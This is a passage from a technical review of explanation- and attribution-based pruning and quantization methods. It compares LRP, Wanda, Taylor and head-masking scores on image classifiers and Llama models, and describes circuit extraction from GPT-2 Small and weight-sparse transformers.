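On this one input, Wanda would give its highest score, 3, to the weight from neuron 3 to B. LRP ranks that weight low because B hardly affects the output. A weakness of this version of LRP is that it gives no relevance to the connection from neuron 3 to A, even though deleting that connection would raise A's input from 3 to 4. A related rule, which divides by the plain total and keeps negative shares, would give neuron 3 a relevance of about −0.12.

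### Image classifiers with fine-tuning

Yeom and colleagues compared LRP with weight magnitude, the first-order Taylor score and the gradient alone. They took classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and adapted each one to a smaller dataset. Then they removed 5 per cent of the original filters at a time and fine-tuned after every round. The table shows percentage accuracy on new pictures and how many billion operations the pruned networks need to classify one picture.

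| Network and dataset | Filters removed | Unpruned | Weight | Taylor | LRP | Operations, Taylor | Operations, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Scene 15 | 55% | 88.3 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 85.4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| ResNet-50, Event 8 | 55% | 96.2 | 88.3 | 87.6 | 94.2 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-50, Cats & Dogs | 60% | 98.4 | 97.0 | 96.3 | 98.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| VGG-16, Scene 15 | 55% | 88.6 | 82.1 | 83.0 | 84.0 | 4.7 | 6.9 |
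| VGG-16, Oxford Flower 102 | 70% | 82.3 | 71.8 | 72.1 | 74.6 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 91.0 | 93.4 | 93.3 | 93.4 | 8.1 | 9.9 |

LRP leads clearly on ResNet-50, by about five points over Taylor on Scene 15. Its lead is smaller on VGG-16 and disappears on CIFAR-10. All the pruned networks did better than the unpruned one on CIFAR-10, so that test hardly distinguishes between the scores.

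These comparisons fix the number of filters removed, but not the amount of computation saved. On VGG-16 with Scene 15, the network pruned with LRP is one percentage point more accurate than the one pruned with Taylor, but it needs about 50% more operations. On the flowers dataset, it needs nearly twice as many as Taylor's. For someone pruning for speed, a comparison at equal computation would be more useful, and it could well favour Taylor on VGG-16.

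The difference arises because LRP removed more filters from the later layers and Taylor removed more from the early ones, where each filter requires more computation. The way LRP conserves relevance may be part of the reason. Total relevance is the same in every layer, so a filter receives on average 1/64 of it in a layer of 64 filters and 1/512 in a layer of 512. The later layers of VGG-16 have more filters, so their average score per filter is lower.

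Because of this conservation, the score doesn't need to be rescaled for each layer. The other three scores have different scales in different layers, so Yeom and colleagues had to rescale them layer by layer. Without rescaling, those scores sometimes led to deletions that cut the network's input off from its output.

### Image classifiers without fine-tuning

The gaps were much larger when Yeom and colleagues did no fine-tuning. They drew three ImageNet categories at random, deleted the other 997 outputs, and chose which filters to prune using ten pictures per category. They averaged the results over 20 draws. The table shows LRP's largest lead over each of the other methods at any level of pruning, in percentage points.

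| LRP's largest lead over | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 9.6 | 61.8 | 51.8 |
| Gradient | 28.0 | 63.6 | 54.5 |
| Weight magnitude | 27.1 | 48.3 | 30.2 |

These are the widest gaps, so the typical lead must be smaller. Still, a gap of 61.8 points means the Taylor-pruned ResNet-18 scored at most 38.2 per cent, when guessing among three categories would give 33 per cent.

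In a second test, they pruned the same kinds of network for telling cats from dogs, using ten pictures of each. Accuracy stayed close to 100 per cent during pruning with LRP but fell significantly with the other scores. In 2 of 20 runs, the accuracy of the LRP-pruned VGG-16 dropped when about half the filters had been removed, then recovered. They could not explain this. The task is also easy for a network that has learned to distinguish many breeds of dog.

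So a better score seems to matter most when nobody can retrain the network afterwards. Yeom and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning can repair the damage from a poor choice if the network has enough capacity left.

### Language models: LRP against Wanda

Retraining a large language model is expensive, so one might expect LRP to do especially well there. *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three Llama models. Much of the same group had already used LRP to prune transformer image classifiers in *Pruning by Explaining Revisited* (2024). According to Hatefi and colleagues, that earlier study found that integrated gradients, an explanation method that averages slopes over a series of inputs, gave noisy scores for units inside a network.

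For the Llama models, they removed individual weights rather than whole units, deleting half of those feeding each neuron. They used 128 reference samples of general web text, each 2,048 tokens long, and did not fine-tune the models. They measured average accuracy on seven standard tests and perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better.

| Score | TinyLlama: perplexity, accuracy | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
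|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 7.98, 48.7% | 5.48, 59.7% | 6.13, 63.9% |
| Weight magnitude | 24.42, 41.4% | 16.13, 51.3% | 206.82, 38.8% |
| Wanda | 11.52, 45.5% | 6.94, 55.9% | 9.86, 57.1% |
| LRP | 11.85, 44.7% | 7.14, 54.7% | 9.82, 55.2% |

Wanda did slightly better than the relevance-based score on five of the six measures. Both did far better than weight magnitude, so activations carry useful information, but tracing relevance back from the output added nothing here.

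LRP improved with more data, and with 8,192 reference samples its perplexity on TinyLlama fell to 11.35, below Wanda's 11.52. At about five seconds per sample, that takes over eleven hours, compared with about two minutes for Wanda on 128 samples. LRP also needed around 60 gigabytes of memory for one sample, while Wanda needed about 5.

LRP gives high scores to a small set of weights, while Wanda spreads them more evenly. This probably makes Wanda safer for general compression, which has to preserve many skills. LRP did better when Hatefi and colleagues pruned OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million weights, to keep only its ability to do the naming task that GPT-2's name movers perform.

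### Subtracting one behaviour from another

Hatefi and colleagues also used LRP to remove an unwanted behaviour. They computed each part's average relevance twice, once on general text and once on prompts that produce the behaviour, and subtracted:

R(difference) = R(general) − R(undesired)

They then deleted the parts with the lowest differences. Suppose one neuron scores 0.02 on general text and 0.30 on toxic output, while another scores 0.50 and 0.60. The second neuron is more relevant to toxic output, but they would delete the first one sooner because its difference is lower (−0.28 versus −0.10). The subtraction protects parts that the model also needs for other things.

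To reduce toxicity, they used 93 prompts to which OPT-125M gave highly toxic replies, as scored by the automatic rater Perspective API, and 128 samples of general text. Removing 100 neurons, about 0.3 per cent of those in the layers they pruned, lowered the average toxicity of the replies without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text. Removing neurons chosen by Wanda or plain gradients worked less well. To reduce repetition, they deleted about 7,000 individual weights, or 0.03 per cent of those in the same layers, and the replies became more varied.

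This is the closest a pruning score comes to correcting a model instead of just shrinking it. But Hatefi and colleagues measured the prompt-by-prompt results for both behaviours on the same prompts they used to choose what to delete, so these results are weak evidence about new prompts. The effect also varied from prompt to prompt. Some of the 53 repetition prompts are explicit requests to repeat, such as "Repeat this forever:", and a model that repeats itself there is following an instruction. Hatefi and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on reference samples that isolate the unwanted behaviour from general abilities.

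### Scoring heads by switching them off

All these scores estimate the effect of a deletion without carrying it out. Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, measured it directly for attention heads. They masked one head at a time and recorded the average rise in loss on reasoning problems:

Δ(h) = average of [ L(without head h) − L(intact) ]

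They rescaled these values to an importance factor I(h) between 1 and 10, and scored each weight in head h as |w| · I(h), so small weights in unimportant heads are removed first. Weights in layers of neurons don't belong to any head, so each received the average factor of the heads in the same layer.

The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct cover maths problems (GSM8K), yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge).

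| Method | Weights removed | GSM8K | StrategyQA | ARC-Challenge | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0% | 79.5% | 69.5% | 81.1% | 6.2 |
| Wanda | 10% | 59.5% | 65.0% | 68.7% | 8.4 |
| Head masking | 10% | 71.5% | 65.5% | 74.2% | 8.4 |
| Wanda | 20% | 72.1% | 60.5% | 43.9% | 8.7 |
| Head masking | 20% | 65.4% | 63.1% | 70.8% | 9.6 |
| Wanda | 50% | 1.7% | 51.7% | 8.5% | 55.6 |
| Head masking | 50% | 0.5% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 428.2 |

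Head masking did better in five of the six comparisons at 10 and 20 per cent, especially on the science questions. At 50 per cent the model's performance collapsed, which Sheth and colleagues attribute to the crude treatment of the neuron layers. On a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, the methods were within 1.5 points of each other at 10 and 20 per cent, and head masking did better on all three tests at 50 per cent.

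Some of the results are odd, which makes single comparisons hard to trust. With Wanda, Llama-3 solved more maths problems after losing 20 per cent of its weights than after losing 10. Mistral answered more science questions correctly with 50 per cent of its weights removed than with 20, whichever method chose the weights. Some scores are far below chance, such as 6.9 per cent on yes-or-no questions. Sheth and colleagues counted an answer only if it appeared on the last line in a fixed format, so the scores may partly measure whether the model still follows that format.

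Wanda may also have performed below its best here. In experiments by Hatefi and colleagues, it kept perplexity below 10 after removing half of Llama-3-8B's weights, although that version of the model had no instruction tuning and the reference samples were different.

Masking heads one by one also misses dormant backups like those in GPT-2.

### Keeping the important weights precise

Quantization also shrinks a model, by storing its weights less precisely. Models normally use 16 bits per weight. With 2 bits, each weight in a row must take one of four evenly spaced values. If the weights in a row range from −1 to 2, those values are −1, 0, 1 and 2, and each weight moves to the nearest one.

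Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, keep about 0.35 per cent of the weights at 16 bits and quantize the rest. They choose which to keep with a score of three factors:

|w| · |g| · |w(quantized) − w|

The product of the second and third factors is a first-order estimate of how much quantizing the weight will change the loss, and the product of the first and second is the Taylor score for deleting it. If two weights in the row above, 0.9 and 0.6, have the same slope and both move to 1, the first scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 times the slope and the second scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 times the slope, so the score favors keeping the smaller weight at full precision.

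Xiao and colleagues say they include the first factor because a weight near an allowed value would otherwise score almost zero, even if the model depends on it. Multiplying by this factor doesn't fully fix the problem, since a weight of exactly 1 still scores zero.

They count 32 bits for each weight they keep, which brings the average to about 2.1 bits per weight. The table compares their method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SliM-LLM, the strongest competing method at 2 bits. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 per cent, and Spider tests the ability to write database queries.

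| Test | 16 bits | Task-Circuit, 2 bits | SliM-LLM, 2 bits | Task-Circuit, 3 bits | SliM-LLM, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.5% | 36.1% | 20.1% | 67.1% | 66.2% |
| MMLU | 66.5% | 49.2% | 34.8% | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| Spider | 67.6% | 21.9% | 0.0% | 60.4% | 58.3% |

The gains at 2 bits are large, though the model still loses half its maths ability. At 3 bits the lead is only one or two points. As with pruning, the choice of score matters most when compression seriously damages the model.

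Xiao and colleagues also tried simpler scores in the same procedure. On MMLU at 2 bits, keeping the largest weights gave 33.0 per cent accuracy, and keeping those with the largest gradients gave 42.7. The Taylor score |w| · |g| reached 47.9 per cent, and all three factors together reached 49.2. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the Taylor score, which is a standard pruning score. When they summed the gradients without taking absolute values, so that positive and negative gradients cancelled, accuracy dropped to 34.2 per cent.

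The choice of reference samples mattered about as much as the method. On the humanities part of MMLU at 2 bits, the model scored 48.0 per cent when the samples were humanities questions, 37.6 when they were science questions and 31.2 when they were Wikipedia text. SliM-LLM, the weaker method, scored 35.3 with humanities questions, which was higher than the stronger method scored with Wikipedia text.

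### How the choice of tokens can spoil a score

In the Fragility study, Mishra examined which of the model's output tokens to score. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and the working usually states the answer already. This weakens the natural test of whether a head matters for a maths problem, which is to switch it off and measure how much less likely the correct answer becomes. The model only has to copy the answer from its working, and it can do that with most heads missing.

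Mishra tested two models with about 1.5 billion weights and two with about 7 billion. One model in each pair had learned to reason by distillation from a stronger model. When the reasoning steps were visible, the loss on the answer tokens was almost zero in all four models. Hiding the steps raised the loss by 1.2 to 1.7. In each distilled model, one attention head received at least 96 per cent of the total importance under the answer-token score, so the ranking of the other heads was close to arbitrary.

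Mishra then pruned heads using two rankings, one based on answer tokens and one on reasoning tokens, and compared them when pruning had halved the model's accuracy on GSM8K. For the small models, this meant removing 40 or 44 of 336 heads.

| Model | Runs | Accuracy lost by scoring answer tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, distilled | 5 | 27.6 points | 18.8 to 37.3 |
| 1.5B, not distilled | 5 | 32.2 points | 26.4 to 38.6 |
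| 7B, distilled | 3 | −1.1 points | −18.6 to 21.2 |
| 7B, not distilled | 3 | 20.5 points | −7.4 to 38.4 |

On the small models, the drop in performance is large and appears in every run. At 7B, the differences vary too much for three runs to settle the question. Pruning by weight magnitude left the small distilled model with an accuracy of about 1 per cent, even worse than the results with carefully chosen tokens would suggest for a sensible score.

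This result does not refute Sheth and colleagues, because Mishra checked their method and found that it does not score answers that follow the model's own working. But the result shows that measuring a head's effect directly does not prevent mistakes if the effect is measured on the wrong output.

Perplexity would not have reliably revealed the problem. On the 7B model without distillation, pruning by answer tokens gave lower average accuracy but a better loss on the reasoning text. This weakens the evidence from studies that use perplexity alone to show that a deletion was harmless, including the toxicity experiment on OPT.

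Scores for single neurons were also unreliable because they varied with the choice of reference samples. Mishra split the samples in half and scored neurons by ablation on each half. In the small distilled model, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37 for groups of 30, and 0.78 for groups of 100. Importance was therefore reproducible only for groups of about 100 neurons, whereas attention heads are large enough to measure one at a time.

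Mishra also tried to find parts that matter specifically for reasoning, by subtracting each part's importance on matched text without reasoning from its importance on reasoning text. Ablating the top 1 per cent of neurons by this score raised the loss by 0.42, compared with 0.70 for the neurons with the highest importance before the subtraction. Most of the parts that reasoning depends on most are also important for other text.

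Hatefi and colleagues used a similar subtraction with more success, but for a different purpose. They wanted to find parts the model could do without, which subtraction favours, though it is a poor guide to which parts a model must keep.

### How much understanding the scores require

None of these methods requires a person to know what any unit represents. LRP, for example, gives a filter that detects beaks the same score as one that detects water if both contribute equally to the output. The scores are called "explanation-based" because they come from methods for explaining a network's predictions.

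The scores don't seem to identify a single correct set of important parts either. Yeom and colleagues trained small networks with 3,000 hidden neurons to sort points on a plane, then deleted a third of the neurons. With five reference samples per class, pruning by LRP kept accuracy within about three points of the original on all three tasks, and pruning by weight magnitude kept it within four. But the neurons each score ranked lowest were almost entirely different. The two sets of 250 lowest-ranked neurons overlapped by 0.2, 3.3 and 9.8 per cent on the three tasks, compared with 8.3 per cent expected by chance. These networks were far larger than the tasks required, so there were many good ways to shrink them.

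Yang, Jang and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning*. They pruned T5, an early language model, separately for each of six tasks, scoring neurons by activation times slope. As a control, they also pruned using the same score computed for randomly chosen wrong outputs. The control usually did worse than the score for the right output, but sometimes did about as well. In those cases, the score must have mostly reflected which neurons matter in general rather than which matter for the task. Pruning by activation alone did no better than pruning at random.

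The best way to locate important parts may be to learn their scores directly, without relying on explanation. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) does this through training. Each step picks a random budget k, leaves the k top-scoring parts of a language model mostly unchanged, and replaces most of the activity of the other parts with their activity on a contrasting prompt. It then adjusts the scores to better preserve the model's original answer. On a public benchmark for locating the parts behind a behaviour, this method scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. In the paper's own tests, it also beat a version of LRP designed for transformers. The benchmark doesn't measure how well a permanently pruned model works, but pruning needs the same kind of ranking.

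People use their knowledge of the task to choose the reference samples and the output to score, and a mistake in either choice can do more harm than a poor formula. Because the scores measure contributions to that output on those samples, pruning by them will tend to preserve a shortcut. On ordinary photographs of waterbirds, for example, a filter that detects water contributes to the right answer, so LRP would rank it highly and the filter would be kept. Yeom and colleagues suggest checking pruned networks with LRP heatmaps, which mark the parts of a picture that led to a decision, but a person would still have to recognise that the water shouldn't count.

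## Circuit extraction experiments: running one task on a small part of a model

Researchers have mapped circuits for several narrow tasks in GPT-2 Small. The best known is for the naming task with Mary and John. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes its 26 attention heads by role. Besides the name movers and their backups, the circuit includes heads that detect a repeated name and heads that suppress it. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so someone who needed only this task might hope to keep those 26 and delete the rest.

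### Why finding a circuit does not save computation

To find a circuit, researchers ablate parts of the model, often by replacing a part's output with its output on a different prompt. If the answer barely changes, they leave the part out of the circuit. But the part stays in memory, and the computer still calculates its output before overwriting it. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, point out that the code that intercepts these outputs makes the model slower. They add that deleting everything outside a known circuit gives disastrous results.

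Many methods remove connections, or edges, instead of parts. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion weights and 3.88 million connections between its parts. The resulting circuit kept about 1,550 connections, or 0.04 per cent, and matched the full model's performance on true-or-false expressions. A circuit this small is far easier to study, but it does not run faster. The method replaces the signal on each removed connection with the signal from a run on an altered prompt, so the full model has to run as well. It also uses more memory because it stores every part's output separately instead of adding the outputs into a running total. An attention head still has to run if even one of its connections remains.

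Most of GPT-2 Small's weights are outside its attention heads. The model represents each token with 768 numbers, and each of its 12 layers contains 12 heads and one block of neurons, called an MLP.

| Part | Weights in each | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 4 × 768 × 64 = 196,608 | 144 | 28.3 million |
| MLP | 2 × 768 × 3,072 = 4,718,592 | 12 | 56.6 million |

One MLP has as many weights as 24 heads. Removing every head would save exactly a third of these 84.9 million weights.

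In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) looked for parts that edge pruning had left with no connections. On three tasks in GPT-2 Small, between 43 and 75 per cent of the attention heads had none, but all twelve MLPs were still connected. Deleting those heads, even if it did no harm, would remove only 14 to 25 per cent of the weights.

### Pruning for readers and pruning for speed

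*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) aims for readable circuits, not efficiency. Hamblin and colleagues looked for the smallest part of an image classifier that still computes one feature, meaning the output of one convolutional filter. In the deeper layers, a filter has a separate grid of weights, called a kernel, for each filter in the previous layer. Deleting whole filters makes the network faster, but to get a readable circuit they deleted single kernels, because each kernel is one link in the circuit diagram.

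The experiments used several gradient-based scores from pruning research, but measured the effect on the feature's activation instead of the network's error. They involved no fine-tuning, so any circuit they found was already present in the trained network. In tests on 60 filters from each of several classifiers, using 2,000 images, all the gradient-based scores preserved the features better than weight magnitude did. Only some features survived extreme pruning.

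Hamblin and colleagues measured the correlation between a filter's activations before and after pruning. A circuit whose activations were all half their original size would still score perfectly. That is fine if the circuit only serves as a diagram, but in a working network the later layers would receive the wrong values. They also pruned for particular pictures, which separated the subcircuits that make a polysemantic filter respond to different things.

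Knowing a circuit can save computation without deleting any of the model. A language model normally stores data about every earlier token for each of its attention heads, which takes a lot of memory when the text is long. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical uses of interpretability, describes work that identified "retrieval heads", which are essential for tasks on long texts. The other heads can use a fixed-length store.

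### Extracting a working model from GPT-2 Small

García-Carrasco and colleagues set out to turn a circuit into a model that runs on its own. They go through GPT-2 Small from the last layer back to the first, and do the following for each part:

1. Replace the part's output with its average output over a set of prompts for the task.
2. Measure how much further this moves the model's predictions from those of the original.
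3. If the distance rises by at least a threshold α, put the part back. Otherwise delete it permanently and add its average output as a bias.
4. Move to the next part, leaving all earlier deletions in place.

Researchers can include the MLPs in this procedure or test only the heads. The third step turns patching into pruning. A head that always outputs the same 768 numbers does no computation, so researchers can delete its 196,608 weights and keep only those numbers.

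The distance is the KL divergence. If the original model gives token t the probability P(t) and the altered model gives it Q(t), then

KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t))

Suppose the original model assigns a probability of 0.9 to Mary and 0.1 to John, and ablating the first head changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.037. In one setting for the naming task, the threshold α was 0.0188, so this head would be kept. If ablation instead changed the probabilities to 0.88 and 0.12, the divergence would be about 0.002 and the head would be removed. The threshold applies to each step separately, so small increases in divergence can add up over many steps.

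The three tasks were the naming task, predicting the last letter of a three-letter acronym, and "greater-than", where the model must finish a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The table shows averages over five runs with mean ablation.

| Task | Parts tested | Weights removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Hand-identified heads kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
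| Greater-than | heads | 32.7% | 100% | 100% | 37.5% |
| Greater-than | heads and MLPs | 82.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 25.0% |
| Naming | heads | 28.7% | 97.1% | 100% | 57.4% |
| Naming | heads and MLPs | 72.3% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 35.7% |
| Acronyms | heads | 32.9% | 90.6% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Acronyms | heads and MLPs | 63.7% | 90.6% | 78.6% | 40.0% |

When they tested only heads, the savings came close to the one-third limit. Two heads remained for the acronym task, three for greater-than and about twenty for the naming task. The smallest model, the one for greater-than, had about three MLPs and two heads.

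These percentages leave out the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, which hold around 40 million more weights. As a share of all 124.5 million weights in GPT-2 Small, the three largest savings fall from 83, 72 and 64 per cent to about 56, 49 and 43 per cent.

Pruning both heads and MLPs cut the running time by 83 to 88 per cent. Pruning only heads cut it by 58 to 84 per cent, although on short prompts this removes at most a third of the arithmetic in the layers. With a model this small, a fast graphics card probably spends much of its time starting operations, and the pruned model has fewer to start. Larger models may therefore gain less.

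### How far to trust the accuracy figures

Mean ablation was essential, because with zero ablation García-Carrasco and colleagues could remove only about 20 per cent of the weights before accuracy collapsed. Like Rushing and Nanda, they attribute this to the unusual inputs that later parts of the model receive when earlier parts are set to zero.

The averages may also help the model perform the task. They come from prompts that share a template, so the biases can store whatever those prompts have in common, such as the next token always being a capital letter. This could explain why accuracy on acronyms rose by nine points after 142 heads were removed. If so, the extracted model depends on the template as well as on the circuit.

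The tasks are very narrow. All prompts for a task have the same length, the model predicts one token, and the naming task uses only one of the fifteen available templates. García-Carrasco and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model.

A model can get perfect accuracy on the greater-than task by always answering 99, because the starting years end in 02 to 98. García-Carrasco and colleagues think this is the likely reason that accuracy jumped to 100 per cent for some heavily pruned models with zero ablation. Haider and colleagues tried to prevent this by counting only answers more than ten years away from the starting year, but 99 still counts as correct for every starting year that ends below 89. A better safeguard is to compare the pruned model's whole distribution of answers with the original's, as the KL divergence does.

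García-Carrasco and colleagues also compared their extracted models with distilled ones of similar size. The distilled models reached only 2 per cent on the naming task and 11 to 13 per cent on acronyms, though up to 93 per cent on greater-than. This was a weak baseline because the distilled models started from random weights and had only a small set of prompts to learn from, while the extracted models kept weights from GPT-2's original training. García-Carrasco and colleagues attributed the failure to the lack of data.

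### Whether the extracted part is the original circuit

The pruned model kept few of the heads that researchers had identified by hand. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that many of these heads contribute very little and that others can be replaced by an average. Backup heads are also unnecessary in a model that keeps its name movers. Almost all the heads that the pruned model did keep were on the hand-made lists. It kept 6 per cent of the heads outside the known circuit on the naming task when the MLPs were not pruned, and a smaller share in every other case.

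Haider and colleagues raise a more basic objection to this kind of ablation. When removed parts are replaced with zeros or averages, the pruned circuit might do the task in a different way from the full network. They therefore replace each removed part's activations with those from a misleading prompt, such as one with a different year. With this stricter test they still removed 94 per cent of the heads and half the MLPs on the greater-than task, with 99.2 per cent accuracy. But their circuits need the activations from the misleading prompt, so they are not standalone models. A circuit that does the task in a new way is a problem for anyone who studies the small model to learn about the large one, but not for an engineer who only wants a small model, provided it works on new inputs.

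*APP* (Accelerated Path Patching; Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a standard pruning score can find circuits by itself. It compared the pruned circuits with those found by path patching, which replaces an attention head's signal along one route through the model and measures the effect on the answer, then works backwards from the heads that matter to the heads that feed them. For each of five tasks in GPT-2 Small, the researchers looked for the smallest pruned set of heads that performed as well as the path-patching circuit.

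Pruning alone always kept more heads. The path-patching circuits were at least 48 per cent smaller than those from FLAP, an existing score that combines weights with activation statistics. Andersen and colleagues then devised a contrastive version:

|w| · ‖x(clean) − x(altered)‖

Here x(clean) is the input to weight w on a normal prompt, and x(altered) is the input on a prompt without the information the task needs. A head that behaves identically on both prompts gets a score of zero, however active it is. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", plain FLAP needed 87 heads and the contrastive version needed 38. The circuits found by path patching were still smaller, though in the closest case by only 4 per cent.

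They conclude that pruning misses how heads work together. However, on one task the contrastive score produced a circuit that performed better than the path-patching circuit while sharing fewer heads with it, so there may be no single correct circuit.

They solve this by pruning first and running path patching on what remains, which shortened the search by 60 to 93 per cent. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) similarly use a quick score to narrow the search before edge pruning, and report a 46 per cent speed-up. Both methods save the researcher time but don't make the model itself run faster.

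### Skills broader than a template

Michaud and colleagues asked whether one can extract a broader skill, such as writing Python. They first examined why anyone would start from a general model. In an artificial task, a network had to report whether the number of ones among 16 particular digits was odd or even. None of 40 networks learned this when trained on that task alone, even with two billion examples. When the training also included four simpler tasks with four digits each, 27 of 40 succeeded. The simpler tasks seem to supply intermediate steps that the harder one needs, though Michaud and colleagues stress that the task is contrived.

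They then trained networks on two separate families of such tasks and tried to prune away one family. Accuracy on the other family fell quickly. A little more training on that family restored its accuracy, but often brought back part of the unwanted skill too, although the training contained no examples of it. The amount that returned varied a good deal between networks.

A penalty on whole neurons helped. They trained the network further on the wanted task while also minimising

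R = Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θᵢ²)

where g runs over the neurons and the θᵢ are all the weights of one neuron. This pushes entire neurons towards zero. Afterwards they could prune more, and the unwanted skill did not return.

On real data, Michaud and colleagues compared pruning with distillation. For recognising handwritten even digits, they compared how many neurons and training examples each method needed to reach 97 per cent accuracy. Pruning did better throughout, and only pruning reached the target consistently with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. For Python, they pruned Llama-3.2-1B and trained it further on code. The pruned model reached a given loss with fewer weights and less data than models distilled from the larger Llama-3.1-8B.

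As in the GPT-2 experiments, the distilled models started from random weights, so pruning had the advantage of starting from a trained model. The result is useful to someone who already has a general model, but it does not show that distillation is worse when the student is also pretrained. The experiments also did not measure which other skills the pruned Llama kept.

After enough further training, models with randomly chosen parts removed did as well as models with the lowest-scoring parts removed, as ranked by attribution. This counts against the idea that Python has a circuit of its own. In one comparison, both kinds of model reached a loss of about 1.3. Inaccurate attribution scores may partly explain the result. Michaud and colleagues removed both neurons and whole dimensions of the running total, and the scores' correlation with the measured effect of ablation was 0.80 for neurons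 but only 0.05 for dimensions.

Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a circuit as sparsely as SAE features do, which suggests that circuits can also be compact in terms of neurons. The two findings are compatible if each behaviour uses few neurons but Python as a whole involves thousands of behaviours.

### Training models to have small circuits

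Researchers can train a model so that its circuits are small, rather than search for circuits in an ordinary model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily take part in many computations at once.

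They tested the models on 20 tasks that each required a simple choice, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a set of on-off switches to find the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation over the general training data. The circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

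The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether to close one list or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause these mistakes in both the circuit and the whole model, as well as in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting behavior on new inputs is stronger evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit.

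*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) replicates the main results but finds that the same pruning method also reaches a low loss on a nonsense task. The pruned model lacks important attention patterns, and some of its nodes play a different role than they do in the full model. Low loss after pruning is therefore weak evidence that the full model uses the circuit, even when the circuit is small.

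Gao and colleagues estimate that the sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. In a model with a fixed total number of weights, allowing fewer of them to be nonzero shrinks the circuits but makes predictions worse. Making the model wider while holding the number of nonzero weights constant shrinks the circuits and improves predictions, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists both the extra computation and the limit on size as unsolved problems.

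OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes either making this training more efficient or extracting sparse circuits from ordinary models. Gao and colleagues began work on the second approach by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type.

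Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a new model. They approximate a table of weights W by a product of two tables that consist mostly of zeros:

W ≈ AB

Column i of A and row i of B form a unit that connects a few inputs to a few outputs. When A and B replaced one MLP weight matrix at a time, in models up to Qwen3.5-27B, it took fewer connections to reach a given level of task performance than with competing methods. Replacing all 48 weight matrices in GPT-2 Small's layers also worked, after fine-tuning the nonzero values.

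Yan and colleagues present this as a tool for analysis, but the factorisation comes from research on compression. They set every unit outside the circuit to its average value, so its contribution to the output is constant. In principle, an engineer could replace all those units with a single bias, as García-Carrasco and colleagues did with heads, and get a circuit that is readable and takes less compute to run.

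## Experiments with planted spurious correlations in image classifiers

Removing a shortcut means deleting one feature while keeping the rest of the network, the opposite of circuit extraction, which keeps only one behaviour. It is also harder to tell whether this has worked, because average accuracy is a poor measure of whether a classifier still uses a shortcut such as the image background.

### Why researchers plant a correlation

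Researchers who plant a correlation in the data know which attribute is spurious and which images break the pattern, so they can test an edit to the network on those images.

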